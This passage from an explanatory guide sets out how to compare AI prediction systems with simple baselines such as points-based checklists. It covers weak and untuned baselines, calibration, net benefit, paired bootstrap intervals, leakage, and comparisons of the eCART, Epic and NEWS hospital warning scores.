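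AI can now do much of this work. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, gave the AI model Claude Opus 5 the data from 36 prediction tasks in leading scientific journals, where researchers had proposed deep-learning models. Each script it wrote had at most 30 minutes to run, without specialised chips. They measured "simple baseline strength":

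(baseline's score − trivial score) / (published model's score − trivial score)

The trivial score comes from a rule such as always predicting the most common outcome. If that rule scores 0.50, the published model 0.90 and the new baseline 0.88, the baseline's strength is (0.88 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50), or 95%. The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and the baselines matched or beat the published model on 12 of them.

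Many of these baselines were not very simple. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced nothing usable, and among the 157 scripts that worked, 85 used boosted decision trees and 47 used neural network software. The instructions also often included the published score, which gave the AI a target. Friedman's objection to judging methods by their share of the possible gain applies to this measure too. Still, the results make it hard for a company or hospital to argue that a decent baseline would take too long to build.

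### Fixing the plan

Before seeing the AI's results, the evaluator should write down the exact version of each baseline, its inputs and threshold, how it handles missing values, which cases will count, and what outcome it has to predict. Cases used to build or adjust a baseline should not also be used to test it. Once the results are in, the evaluator can easily find a plausible reason to prefer a baseline that makes the product look good or bad.

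Researchers often preregister a study by filing a dated plan in a public registry. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that compared novices who could use language models for laboratory work with novices who had only the internet. The researchers registered the trial before it began, and the statistical plan after it had started but before they learned which results came from which group.

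A registered plan also exposes wrong predictions. *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (2026) tested methods for producing artificial records, including clinical ones. The best simple method beat every deep-learning model in 40 of 49 comparisons. When the researchers split the results by the amount of training data, the pattern was the opposite of their registered prediction. Without the registration, they could have claimed they had expected this pattern.

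### How baselines become too weak

A company can beat a weak baseline without having a good product, and the simplest way to get a weak baseline is to pick an outdated rule. Early warning scores date from 1997, and British hospitals have since moved to a newer one, NEWS. A company whose product beat the 1997 score could still truthfully advertise that it beats "an early warning score".

Training a baseline on old data can have the same effect. The Pregnancy Justice software used a simple model that counts words. After the developers retrained it on articles the staff had labelled, its false positive rate fell from 55% to between 10% and 12%. The best language-model versions reached 7% and took 31 to 105 times as long to run. Their improvement over the retrained model was 3 to 5 percentage points, while a comparison with the old one would have shown 48. Northeastern University gives no figures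 for how many relevant articles each version missed, so the gain is uncertain.

A baseline can also be too weak because it has fewer inputs than the AI. If the AI score uses blood tests and the simple model uses only vital signs, the AI's advantage may come entirely from the blood tests. The hospital should compare the product with its current checklist to see what would change on the ward. It should also compare the product with a simple model that uses both vital signs and blood tests, to see whether it needs the product to get that change.

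A baseline may also be untuned, meaning that no one tried different settings for it on practice data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends tuning the baseline with at least as much care and computing as the new method, and stating how much each received. In *Stronger Baseline Models*, Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024) say that clinical researchers commonly omit the baseline or use an untuned linear model.

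A badly chosen threshold for the checklist can be just as misleading. In the example of 100 patients, the checklist and the AI score each flagged 20 patients and found seven true cases. If the company sets the checklist's threshold so high that it flags only nine patients and finds four true cases, the company can report that the AI found seven cases and the checklist found four.

The best count of weak baselines comes from physics. Engineers predict how air and water flow by solving equations on a computer, and can get a faster but rougher answer by using a coarser grid. Many researchers have tried to speed up these calculations with machine learning. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 76 papers that reported beating a standard method, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline.

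They required comparisons to be made at equal accuracy or equal running time, because otherwise a method could look faster just by giving a rougher answer. This is much like comparing warning scores at the same number of alarms. Their second rule was that the standard method must be efficient for the problem, which rules out the equivalent of the 1997 checklist.

When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method won seven. One reported speed-up of about 1,000 times shrank to seven times, and another of 40 to 80 times disappeared. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simpler equations, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. They also invited the original researchers to comment. The researchers disagreed with their judgements in six of the 15 replies, and McGreivy and Hakim changed several entries as a result.

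They also found selective reporting. Of the 76 papers with favourable results, 80% mentioned the speed or cost advantage in the abstract. Of 60 papers on a technique that specialists know to be slower than standard methods, only 8% mentioned relative speed in the abstract. A plan fixed in advance would make such omissions easier to spot.

This evidence concerns research papers on fluid equations, not deployed systems, so the 79% figure can't be applied to AI used in hospitals or welfare agencies. Ellington and colleagues list similar problems in research on gene activity, forecasting and product recommendations, which suggests fluid physics is not unusual. A company testing its own product has at least as much reason as a researcher to choose a baseline it can beat.

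### Baselines for language models

A points rule often can't replace a large language model (LLM), because it can't answer questions or write text. In those cases, the baseline is whatever people would use for the same task without the LLM. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Task for the language model | Existing process | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Advise patients on whether to seek care | Web search or a telephone helpline | A symptom form with fixed advice |
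| Answer questions about benefits | Staff on a phone line | A searchable page of common questions |
| Sort incoming letters | Staff who read them | Keywords or a word-counting model |
| Draft case notes | Caseworkers typing | A template |

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search.

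On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do. Users often left out symptoms and did not always take up a correct suggestion. Neither testing the models alone nor comparing users with random guessing, which they easily beat, would have revealed these problems. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old and newer ones may do better, but the same design would work for testing them.

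Some studies use another language model as the baseline. *ALLMTS* (2026) compares a system for judging medical urgency with a language model alone and with one that can search the web. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compares a structured assistant, which helps patients prepare for an appointment, with a chatbot that has minimal instructions. These comparisons can show whether the extra design work helps, but not whether a clinic should replace its helpline or whether a printed list of questions would prepare patients just as well.

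A plain chatbot is a fair baseline if people already use one. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) gave 101 doctors cases under three conditions: search and reference works without AI, a dedicated AI assistant, and any resource they liked, including commercial AI products. Comparing the assistant with the first condition shows what AI adds to older tools. The third condition is closer to the existing process in a hospital where doctors already consult chatbots, and a new assistant might add little there. A baseline without AI also has to be checked, since someone told to use ordinary search may open a chatbot anyway. The study therefore included a second analysis based on whether each doctor had actually used AI.

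### When there is no existing process

Sometimes an organisation wants AI for a job that nobody does now. Suppose a council wants to predict which of 10,000 households will lose their homes within a year, so that staff can phone 200 of them and offer help. The council has never made such calls. Its existing process is to wait until people arrive at the housing office, and it can measure the costs and outcomes of that process.

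A trivial predictor like the one Ellington and colleagues use sets the lowest standard to beat. Predicting that no household will lose its home gives staff nobody to call, so choosing 200 households at random is a better starting point. If 300 of the 10,000 are going to lose their homes, random calls would reach about six of them. The council could then try an obvious rule, such as calling the 200 households with the largest rent arrears. If that reaches 40, the AI system has to reach more than 40. A system advertised as reaching five times as many as random calls would reach only about 30, which is worse than sorting households by arrears.

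Past records are especially useful here because no calls affected the outcomes. The council can build a points rule from one year's records and test it on the next. If there are too few records to fit weights, staff can choose a few inputs that clearly raise the risk and count each as one point, as in Dawes's equal-weight models. Jung and colleagues are unsure how well their method works with little data, but they note that complex models also struggle in that case.

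## Measuring the difference between the system and the baseline

Once the hospital has settled on its baselines, it runs the AI score and the checklist on the same patients and compares the results. Which one performs better can depend on the measure, so the hospital should choose a measure that suits the decision its staff have to make.

### Why two AUROCs are not enough

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks patients, so it can miss errors in the predicted risks themselves. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of dividing every predicted risk by 10, which leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. But a doctor using those predictions would tell a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer that his risk was 4%, and the man would probably decline a biopsy.

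*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar result for two real prostate cancer models. The model with the higher AUROC (0.67, against 0.61) gave somewhat inaccurate risk estimates. Neither model was more useful than giving a biopsy to every man with a raised blood marker, except for the few men who would refuse a biopsy unless their risk was above 30%.

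*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting AUROC but points out that no particular value makes a model useful. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences and found that accuracy and AUROC were the most common measures.

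The system's AUROC and the baseline's must also be calculated the same way. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a sepsis score that Epic's hospital records software updates every 15 minutes. The AUROC was 0.86 with one score per hospital stay, but 0.62 when the researchers checked every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis within eight hours. The hourly method also gave 24 false alarms for each true one, instead of six. The per-stay method overstates performance because each score is chosen with the outcome already known. For patients who developed sepsis, it is the highest score from the eight hours beforehand, and for everyone else it is the highest from the whole stay. A company could make its product look much better than a checklist by using the per-stay method for the product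 and the hourly method for the checklist.

### Equal sensitivity, equal flags and staff capacity

In an invented group of 10,000 people, 500 are true cases.

| Rule | Flagged | True cases caught | False alarms | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 900 | 300 | 600 | 60% | 33% |
| Checklist | 1,200 | 310 | 890 | 62% | 26% |
| Flag everyone | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 | 100% | 5% |

The checklist catches 10 more cases than the AI but causes 290 more false alarms, so neither is clearly better. The hospital can avoid this trade-off by adjusting the AI's threshold to match the checklist on either sensitivity or number of flags. To match sensitivity, it lowers the threshold until the AI also catches 310 cases, then counts the flags. If the AI needs 960 flags, staff have 240 fewer to review than with the checklist. To match the number of flags, the hospital lowers the threshold until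 the AI also flags 1,200 people, then counts the true cases. The AI is easier to adjust than the checklist because a checklist has few possible totals. A limit of 4 points might flag 1,200 people and a limit of 5 only 700, with no option in between.

When two rules flag the same number of people, the one that catches more true cases must also have fewer false alarms, so it is better no matter how harmful false alarms are. The same is true of a rule that catches as many cases with fewer flags. But the better rule could be different at another number of flags, so the hospital should compare the rules at a number it would actually use.

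Van Calster and colleagues object to first fixing a sensitivity target, such as finding "at least 90%" of cases, because the number of false alarms this requires varies greatly. For example, the AI in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a patient's first six hours in intensive care to predict death within 30 days. Catching 90% of deaths meant flagging 37 of every 100 patients at the hospital where it was developed, and 75 of every 100 in data from 208 other US hospitals. With a limit of 10 flags per 100 patients, the AI caught 52% of deaths at the first hospital and 34% at the others.

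The most realistic limit is usually the number of flags staff can handle. Suppose staff in the invented example can respond to only 600 flags, in no particular order. They would reach two-thirds of the AI's flags, including about 200 true cases, or half of the checklist's, including about 155. The checklist flags 10 more true cases than the AI overall, but staff using it would reach about 45 fewer. If staff respond to the highest scores first, the hospital should compare the top 600 people under each rule.

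*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models in the presence of resource constraints* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) gives formulas for calculating net benefit when resources are limited. In one example, a hospital has only three intensive care beds available, which greatly reduces the benefit a model can achieve. Converting surgical beds for very high-risk patients recovers some of that benefit, but each false alarm then does more harm.

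### Calibration

A score is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. If the score overstates risk, staff who act at a predicted risk of 20% will call doctors to patients who don't need them.

The simplest check is to compare the average predicted risk with the actual rate of the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUROC was high, at 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

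An average can also hide large errors. In data from Stanford, Ismukhamedova and colleagues' AI overestimated the risk of death by less than two percentage points on average. For the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, it overestimated by almost 17 points, and these are the patients a hospital would flag. An evaluator should therefore group patients by predicted risk and compare predictions with outcomes in each group.

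For a checklist, the predicted risk is the outcome rate at each total score. The evaluator can recalibrate an AI score by fitting a logistic regression that predicts local outcomes from the score. This normally changes the predicted risks without changing the ranking of cases.

A fair comparison adjusts both methods to local data or neither. Ismukhamedova and colleagues adjusted their AI using the development hospital's data, but used published formulas to convert two established severity scores, SOFA and SAPS-II, into probabilities. The adjustment may explain part of the AI's lead in calibration, but it does not explain the AI's lead in AUROC (0.90 against 0.73 and 0.79).

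### Net benefit

Net benefit combines true cases and false alarms in one number. It requires a judgement about *p*, the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile. A doctor willing to do at most 10 biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has a *p* of 10%. At exactly this risk, the expected benefit of acting equals the expected harm:

*p* × benefit of acting on a true case = (1 − *p*) × harm of a false alarm

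The harm of a false alarm is therefore *p*/(1 − *p*) times the benefit of catching a true case. At 10%, that is one-ninth, so nine false alarms cancel out one true case. The formula is:

Net benefit = (TP − FP × *p*/(1 − *p*)) / N

TP is the number of true positives (true cases caught), FP is the number of false positives (false alarms), and N is the number of people assessed. Leaving out the division by N gives "net true positives", which are easier to picture. A result of 233 is as good as catching 233 true cases with no false alarms.

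At a *p* of 10%, the AI scores 300 − 600/9, or about 233. The checklist scores 310 − 890/9, or about 211. Flagging everyone scores 500 − 9,500/9, or about −556, which is much worse than flagging no one.

| *p* | AI | Checklist | Flag everyone | Flag no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 233.3 | 211.1 | −555.6 | 0 |
| 3% | 281.4 | 282.5 | 206.2 | 0 |

At 3%, a false alarm matters much less and the checklist does slightly better. The two tie when the benefit of the checklist's 10 extra true cases equals the harm of its 290 extra false alarms, so *p*/(1 − *p*) = 10/290 and *p* is about 3.3%.

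*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows how to compare a rule with flagging everyone or no one. A rule beats flagging no one if its PPV is above *p*, and it beats flagging everyone if the share of true cases among the people it doesn't flag is below *p*. In the example, that share is about 2.2% for both the checklist and the AI. So flagging everyone is best when *p* is below about 2.2%, the checklist is best from there to 3.3%, the AI is best from 3.3% to 33%, and flagging no one is best above 33%.

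The example keeps the same people flagged as *p* changes. In practice, a hospital willing to act at a 3% risk would also lower the AI's threshold to 3%, which might give the AI the higher net benefit again. A decision curve accounts for this by plotting net benefit against *p* with the threshold on predicted risk set equal to *p* at each point, so it depends on calibration.

*Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* advises researchers to name the decision and leave out implausible values of *p*. For example, nobody should demand an 80% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. For ADNEX, doctors from several countries suggested a range of 5% to 40% for advanced surgery. If one method is best across the whole range, nobody has to agree on an exact *p*, but if the curves cross, the hospital has to decide how harmful a false alarm is. Vickers and colleagues warn against choosing *p*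 from the part of the curve where the model does best.

Decision curves also make the weakness of AUROC clearer. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) proves that a higher AUROC raises the upper bound on the area under a net benefit curve but not the lower bound, so a score can rank patients well and still be useless.

### Objections to net benefit

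The most obvious objection is that *p* is a matter of opinion. Hoessly accepts that net benefit becomes arbitrary if *p* is not tied to real harms and benefits. Vickers and colleagues reply that a doctor who can't say whether a 40% risk is high can't use the model to make a decision anyway. Their reply shows that someone has to choose *p*, but not that they will choose it well. That is a good reason to report results for a range of values.

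Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that net benefits at different values of *p* can be averaged or compared only under specific assumptions. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, averages over every possible *p*, including implausible ones. Flores and colleagues have developed a version that covers only a plausible range of *p*, which could help a company choose one model for many hospitals.

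Another criticism is that net benefit ignores limits on staff. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models for improving palliative and end-of-life care outcomes* (2021) therefore sets the threshold by the number of alerts staff can handle. The standard calculation also treats an unflagged patient as untreated, although a worried nurse may call a doctor anyway. The paper allows for patients who get the right care without an alert, so it counts only a model's improvement over routine care.

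The newest objection concerns groups that benefit by different amounts. In *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine two groups of equal size in which half the people are ill. Treating an ill person adds 60 points of quality of life in the first group and 45 in the second. Treating a healthy person subtracts 4 points in the first and 3 in the second, so *p* is 6.25% in both. The model identifies 90% of the ill people in the first group and 98% in the second.

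The model has a slightly higher overall net benefit than treating everyone (0.469 against 0.467), but average quality of life is slightly higher when everyone is treated (91.50 against 91.49). Net benefit counts every true case equally, although a missed case does more harm in the first group.

The difference is tiny, but the reasoning is sound. Wang and colleagues also cite advice from Vickers and others to start with the whole population, because there are often too few data to judge groups separately. The two views are compatible, since the problem arises only when the method with the higher net benefit differs between groups. If the AI's net benefit is higher in every group, it is also higher overall.

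The basic formula leaves out the burden of using the model. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one true case, then subtracting one divided by that number from the result. At a *p* of 10%, the AI's lead over the checklist is 22 net true positives per 10,000 people, or about one per 450. The lead would disappear if the extra trouble of using the AI brought the doctor's answer below 450.

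### Uncertainty in the difference

The AI's lead of 22 might be due to chance. The evaluator can measure this with a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 10,000 people at random from the original 10,000, allowing the same person to appear more than once.
2. Apply both rules to this new group and record the difference in net true positives.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the differences.

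The remaining differences form a 95% interval. If some people have several records, the evaluator should draw people instead of records.

Testing both rules on the same people makes the estimated difference much more precise, because a group with unusually few true cases lowers both scores and so changes the difference less. Suppose the AI and the checklist catch 250 of the same cases and share 400 false alarms. The interval for the AI's lead is about 1 to 44. If the evaluator treated the results as coming from separate groups, the interval would be about −27 to 71. The interval for the difference can therefore exclude zero even when the separate intervals for the AI and the checklist overlap.

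Vickers and colleagues argued in 2023 that a confidence interval should not decide whether to use a model. In their example of 600 men, a prostate model had a higher net benefit than giving everyone a biopsy, equivalent to avoiding nine biopsies per 100 men, but the difference was not statistically significant (p-value 0.058). To have a reasonable chance of a significant result, a study would need four or five times as many men at a threshold *p* of 10%, and about 12,000 men at 7.5%. They compare the choice to one between two buses, where someone who has to leave now should take the bus more likely to arrive on time, even if the evidence is weak.

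Kathleen Kerr and other critics say policymakers need an estimate of the uncertainty, especially when the current policy is to treat no one. Vickers and colleagues agree that a real possibility of harm is a reason to collect more data, but would use whichever method looks better so far in the meantime. That makes sense for a doctor choosing between two free formulas, but a hospital considering a contract for an AI product can keep its checklist while it collects more data, and the contract may be hard to reverse.

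### Superiority and non-inferiority

If the AI costs more than the checklist, the hospital should require superiority, meaning that the whole interval for the difference is above zero or, better, above the smallest gain worth paying for. If the AI saves nurses a lot of time, the hospital might accept slightly worse results and test for non-inferiority, which means showing that the AI is not worse than the checklist by more than a set margin.

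Suppose the hospital will accept a loss of up to 10 net true positives per 10,000 people. An interval of −6 to 20 passes because all of it is above −10. An interval of −15 to 30 fails, even though its midpoint is slightly higher. The hospital has to set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone could choose a margin of 16 afterward so that both intervals pass.

A confidence interval that includes zero does not show that two methods are equally good. Ismukhamedova and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they added heart tracings and radiology reports to their model. The largest gain in AUROC compatible with their data was 0.0019, but they describe such figures as confidence limits, not equivalence margins. A hospital could also test whether the checklist is non-inferior to the AI. If it is, and it costs less, the hospital has little reason to buy the AI.

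### Subgroups

Overall results can hide poor performance for some patients. In Ismukhamedova and colleagues' study, AUROC was 0.95 for patients aged 18 to 49 but 0.85 for those aged 80 or over, who were also the most likely to die. Their subgroup audit scored only the AI, so it doesn't show whether deaths among older patients are harder for any method to predict or whether this AI is especially bad at predicting them. Scoring the baseline checklist in the same age groups would help tell these explanations apart. If the checklist's AUROC fell just as much, switching back to it would not help older patients.

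Results for small groups need particular caution. Among 348 Hispanic patients, the interval for the AI's AUROC ran from 0.81 to 0.94, which is too wide to show whether the AI worked better or worse for them than for other patients.

### Later patients at the actual site

The hospital should test both methods on its own patients, using records more recent than the training data. The AUROC of Ismukhamedova and colleagues' AI fell from 0.90 at its home hospital to 0.83 in Bern, 0.77 at Stanford and 0.73 across the 208 US hospitals, where only 18% of its inputs were available.

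Those 208 hospitals also had predictions from APACHE IVa, the severity formula for intensive care patients. Among patients with both predictions, the formula's AUROC was 0.87 and the AI's was 0.72. The formula also had a higher net benefit at every *p* examined. The formula used 24 hours of data and the AI used six, so the AI might still be useful earlier in the stay. But SOFA and SAPS-II also used 24 hours of data, and the AI easily beat them at its home hospital. Its advantage over those two older scores poorly predicted how it would compare with a stronger score at other hospitals.

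Installation errors can matter as much as the model. When Ismukhamedova and colleagues filled in missing values differently in training and in use, the AI's AUROC across the 208 hospitals fell from 0.73 to 0.59. The software gave no error message, and tests at the home hospital would not have revealed the problem.

A silent run tests the complete installation on live patients, but nobody sees the scores, so they can't affect care. Once staff act on alerts, a patient who gets treatment in time and never deteriorates counts as a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues' data came from a silent run at three hospitals near Boston.

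The existing checklist has this problem even during a silent run, because nurses keep acting on it. The comparison may therefore underestimate the checklist. Bail and fraud systems have the related problem of selective labels, where outcomes are known only for people who were released or investigated.

### Leakage

Leakage happens when an input reveals the outcome, or reveals what staff already suspect. It can make an AI look much better than a checklist that uses only vital signs.

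A patient's total length of stay isn't known at the start, and it gives away information about the outcome because a patient who dies within two days has a short stay. Adding it to Ismukhamedova and colleagues' model raised the AUROC for predicting death within 48 hours at Stanford from 0.78 to 0.94.

Timestamps can hide the same problem. At the home hospital, 1,211 intensive care stays had a discharge summary dated within the first six hours, but staff filed 98.6% of these summaries after that period. About 35% of those patients died, compared with 12% overall, so the mere presence of a summary signaled a higher risk of death. Ismukhamedova and colleagues therefore excluded discharge summaries and any measurement filed after the six hours, which removed about a tenth of the measurements.

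Staff suspicion is harder to deal with because the information is available in time. Nurses take more measurements when a patient worries them, and doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a sepsis model that uses those orders may only reflect the doctor's suspicion. Ismukhamedova and colleagues fitted a logistic regression using only the number of times staff had recorded each measurement, without the results. Its AUROC of 0.79 beat SOFA's and almost matched SAPS-II's.

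Removing these counts from a model that also had the results lowered its AUROC by only 0.01, so most of its accuracy did not depend on them. A hospital can run the same check on an AI product if the company allows it. If the product loses most of its lead over the checklist without the inputs that staff create when they are worried, that lead comes mainly from what staff already suspect.

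## Clinical prediction: warning scores for deterioration and sepsis

Medical researchers have often compared machine learning with logistic regression, and the results have depended on how fair the comparisons were. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) examined 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that had tried both. They found 282 pairs of models with an AUROC for each and checked every pair for five possible sources of bias. A pair passed only if the researchers had tested both models soundly and treated them alike in four ways: the available inputs, the handling of numerical inputs, any automatic selection of inputs, and any correction for rare outcomes.

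Machine learning had no advantage on average in the 145 pairs that passed, but in the 137 that failed, its advantage was equivalent to raising an AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81.

The average difference of zero has a fairly wide margin of error. If logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.75, the 95% interval for machine learning would run from about 0.71 to 0.78. Christodoulou and colleagues also classed a comparison as potentially biased if its description was too vague to check. Some of the 137 comparisons in that group may therefore have been fair, and the group's larger gain doesn't prove that bias caused it. On the other hand, the researchers who ran the original studies had seldom tried hard with logistic regression. They checked for curved relationships, such as a risk that rises at both very low and very high temperatures, in only seven of the 71 studies.

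The studies were also small by today's standards. The median study had 1,250 patients and eight true cases per input. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many cases per input as logistic regression to give stable results. The paper also notes that the 2019 review did not examine why the differences varied, so a hospital can't use the review to determine which kinds of data suit machine learning.

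Later reviews of particular conditions mostly agree with the 2019 result. *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025) found no significant difference between the two methods. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients will not benefit from having a blocked artery reopened. The mean AUROC was 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning, but the machine-learning results varied much more (0.65 to 0.98, against 0.78 to 0.87), probably because many of those models were developed on small samples. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* found similarly weak methods and small samples in cancer research.

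Warning scores for hospital wards are a better test of what machine learning can do, because developers can train models on hundreds of thousands of hospital stays and compare them with a strong points-based score.

### How NEWS is added up

The Royal College of Physicians in London published the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012. A nurse scores each of seven items from 0 to 3 and adds the scores, for a total between 0 and 20.

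| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Receiving extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
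| Pulse | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Not fully alert |

Suppose an alert patient takes 22 breaths a minute (2 points) and has an oxygen saturation of 95% without extra oxygen (1), a temperature of 38.4 °C (1), a blood pressure of 108 (1) and a pulse of 96 (1). None of these signs is alarming alone, but they total 6 points, which is above the usual threshold for moderate risk (5) and below the one for high risk (7). If the patient then needs extra oxygen to stay at 95%, the total rises to 8.

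The table allows for curved relationships, since a pulse that is either too slow or too fast adds points. However, NEWS uses only the latest readings, so a patient whose blood pressure has just fallen from 150 to 115 gets the same blood pressure score as one whose pressure is always 115.

### Six scores on the same patients

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system from March 2019 to November 2023. Three were commercial AI products: eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index. The other three were points rules: NEWS, its revision NEWS2, and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). A patient counted as deteriorating if they died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care, which happened in 16,693 stays (4.6%).

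Edelson and colleagues used NEWS totals of 5 and 7 as the moderate and high thresholds. They set the other scores' thresholds to match the sensitivity of NEWS at 5 and its specificity at 7 as closely as possible. Because they matched on individual readings, the scores still differ in how many stays they flag and how many deteriorations they catch.

| Score | AUROC | Stays flagged, moderate | Deteriorations caught, moderate | Stays flagged, high | Deteriorations caught, high |
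|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 | 46,682 | 12,711 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 107,208 | 13,719 | 50,512 | 10,924 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 | 51,491 | 11,238 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 | 29,036 | 7,927 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 | 37,996 | 8,967 |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 | 60,547 | 10,828 |

At the moderate threshold, NEWS caught 66 more deteriorations than eCART but flagged 41,540 more stays, or about 630 extra false alarms for each extra deterioration caught. eCART would have flagged about 24 fewer patients a day across the seven campuses. By net benefit, NEWS would be the better choice only for a hospital willing to act on a risk of deterioration below about 0.16%. At the high threshold, eCART caught 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS and flagged 4,809 fewer stays, so it was better no matter how harmful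 a false alarm is.

The Epic index did worse than NEWS. At the moderate threshold, it flagged 6,170 more stays but caught 370 fewer deteriorations. Its AUROC was lower than that of NEWS at all seven campuses, and lower even than that of MEWS at one.

The comparison at the high threshold is harder to judge, because the index flagged 13,495 fewer stays than NEWS but also caught 2,271 fewer deteriorations. About one in six of the extra stays NEWS flagged was a true case. A hospital that already accepts NEWS at its moderate threshold, where about one flag in eight is a true case, would presumably want those extra flags.

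Edelson and colleagues also compared how much warning the scores gave. At the high threshold, the median was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS, 1 for the Epic index and 0 for the Rothman Index. These medians count each missed deterioration as zero hours of warning. The Rothman Index missed more than half of the deteriorations at this threshold, so its median had to be zero, however early it detected the others.

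### How far to trust eCART's lead

Dana Edelson, the study's lead author, is affiliated with AgileMD, which has a direct interest in the result. AgileMD obtained clearance for eCART from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in June 2024, four months before the study appeared. The good result for NEWS is less suspect than a poor result for a rival product, because a strong free alternative doesn't help AgileMD and a weak rival might.

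The scores also ran under different conditions. The hospitals' software calculated the Epic and Rothman scores live, while the researchers calculated the other four afterwards from stored records. Live calculation can go wrong in ways that later calculation avoids. Staff could also see the live scores, and acting on them may have changed which patients went to intensive care. Edelson and colleagues found similar results at campuses with and without mobile alerts, which makes a large distortion from staff responses less likely.

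The later calculation also helped NEWS because a computer added up the scores. Clifton and colleagues found in Oxford that nurses using paper charts often get the total wrong, so a ward that adds up NEWS by hand would probably get worse results than these.

In a larger study, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) trained the current version of eCART on 901,491 admissions in Illinois and tested it on patients from 21 hospitals in other states. Edelson is also an author of this study, and its results supported the FDA clearance. In the live test of 205,946 admissions, eCART had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.767 for NEWS. Both AUROCs are lower than in the Yale study, probably in part because Churpek and colleagues counted every reading, while Edelson and colleagues drew one reading at random from each stay.

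The live test also included an older version of eCART, which uses logistic regression. Its AUROC was 0.768, compared with 0.767 for NEWS. A hospital that had bought the older version could have ranked its patients about as well with NEWS, a free points-based score.

The new version of eCART uses boosted decision trees, but its lead may also come from its 97 inputs, many of which NEWS lacks. Two of the most important are the patient's highest breathing rate and lowest systolic blood pressure in the past 24 hours, and nurses already record both signs. A points rule that included the day's worst readings might therefore close some of the gap. Fitting a logistic regression to all 97 inputs on the same admissions would help show how much of eCART's lead comes from the method and how much from the inputs.

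One result in the paper seems to favour the older version, a logistic regression, which has an AUROC of 0.812 against the new version's 0.807 in the largest health system in the retrospective data. This could be a misprint, because the paper also reports that the new version did best at every individual hospital, and that its AUROC in the live data from the same system was 0.817, against 0.774 for the older version.

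The evidence against the Epic index is mixed. Edelson and colleagues report that it appeared to beat NEWS in two earlier studies, at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University. At Vanderbilt, the researchers counted calls to the rapid response team as deteriorations. Staff who could see the index may have made some of those calls because it was high, which would make the index look more accurate. This doesn't explain the Michigan result, so a hospital that already has the index should compare it with NEWS on its own patients before switching the index off.

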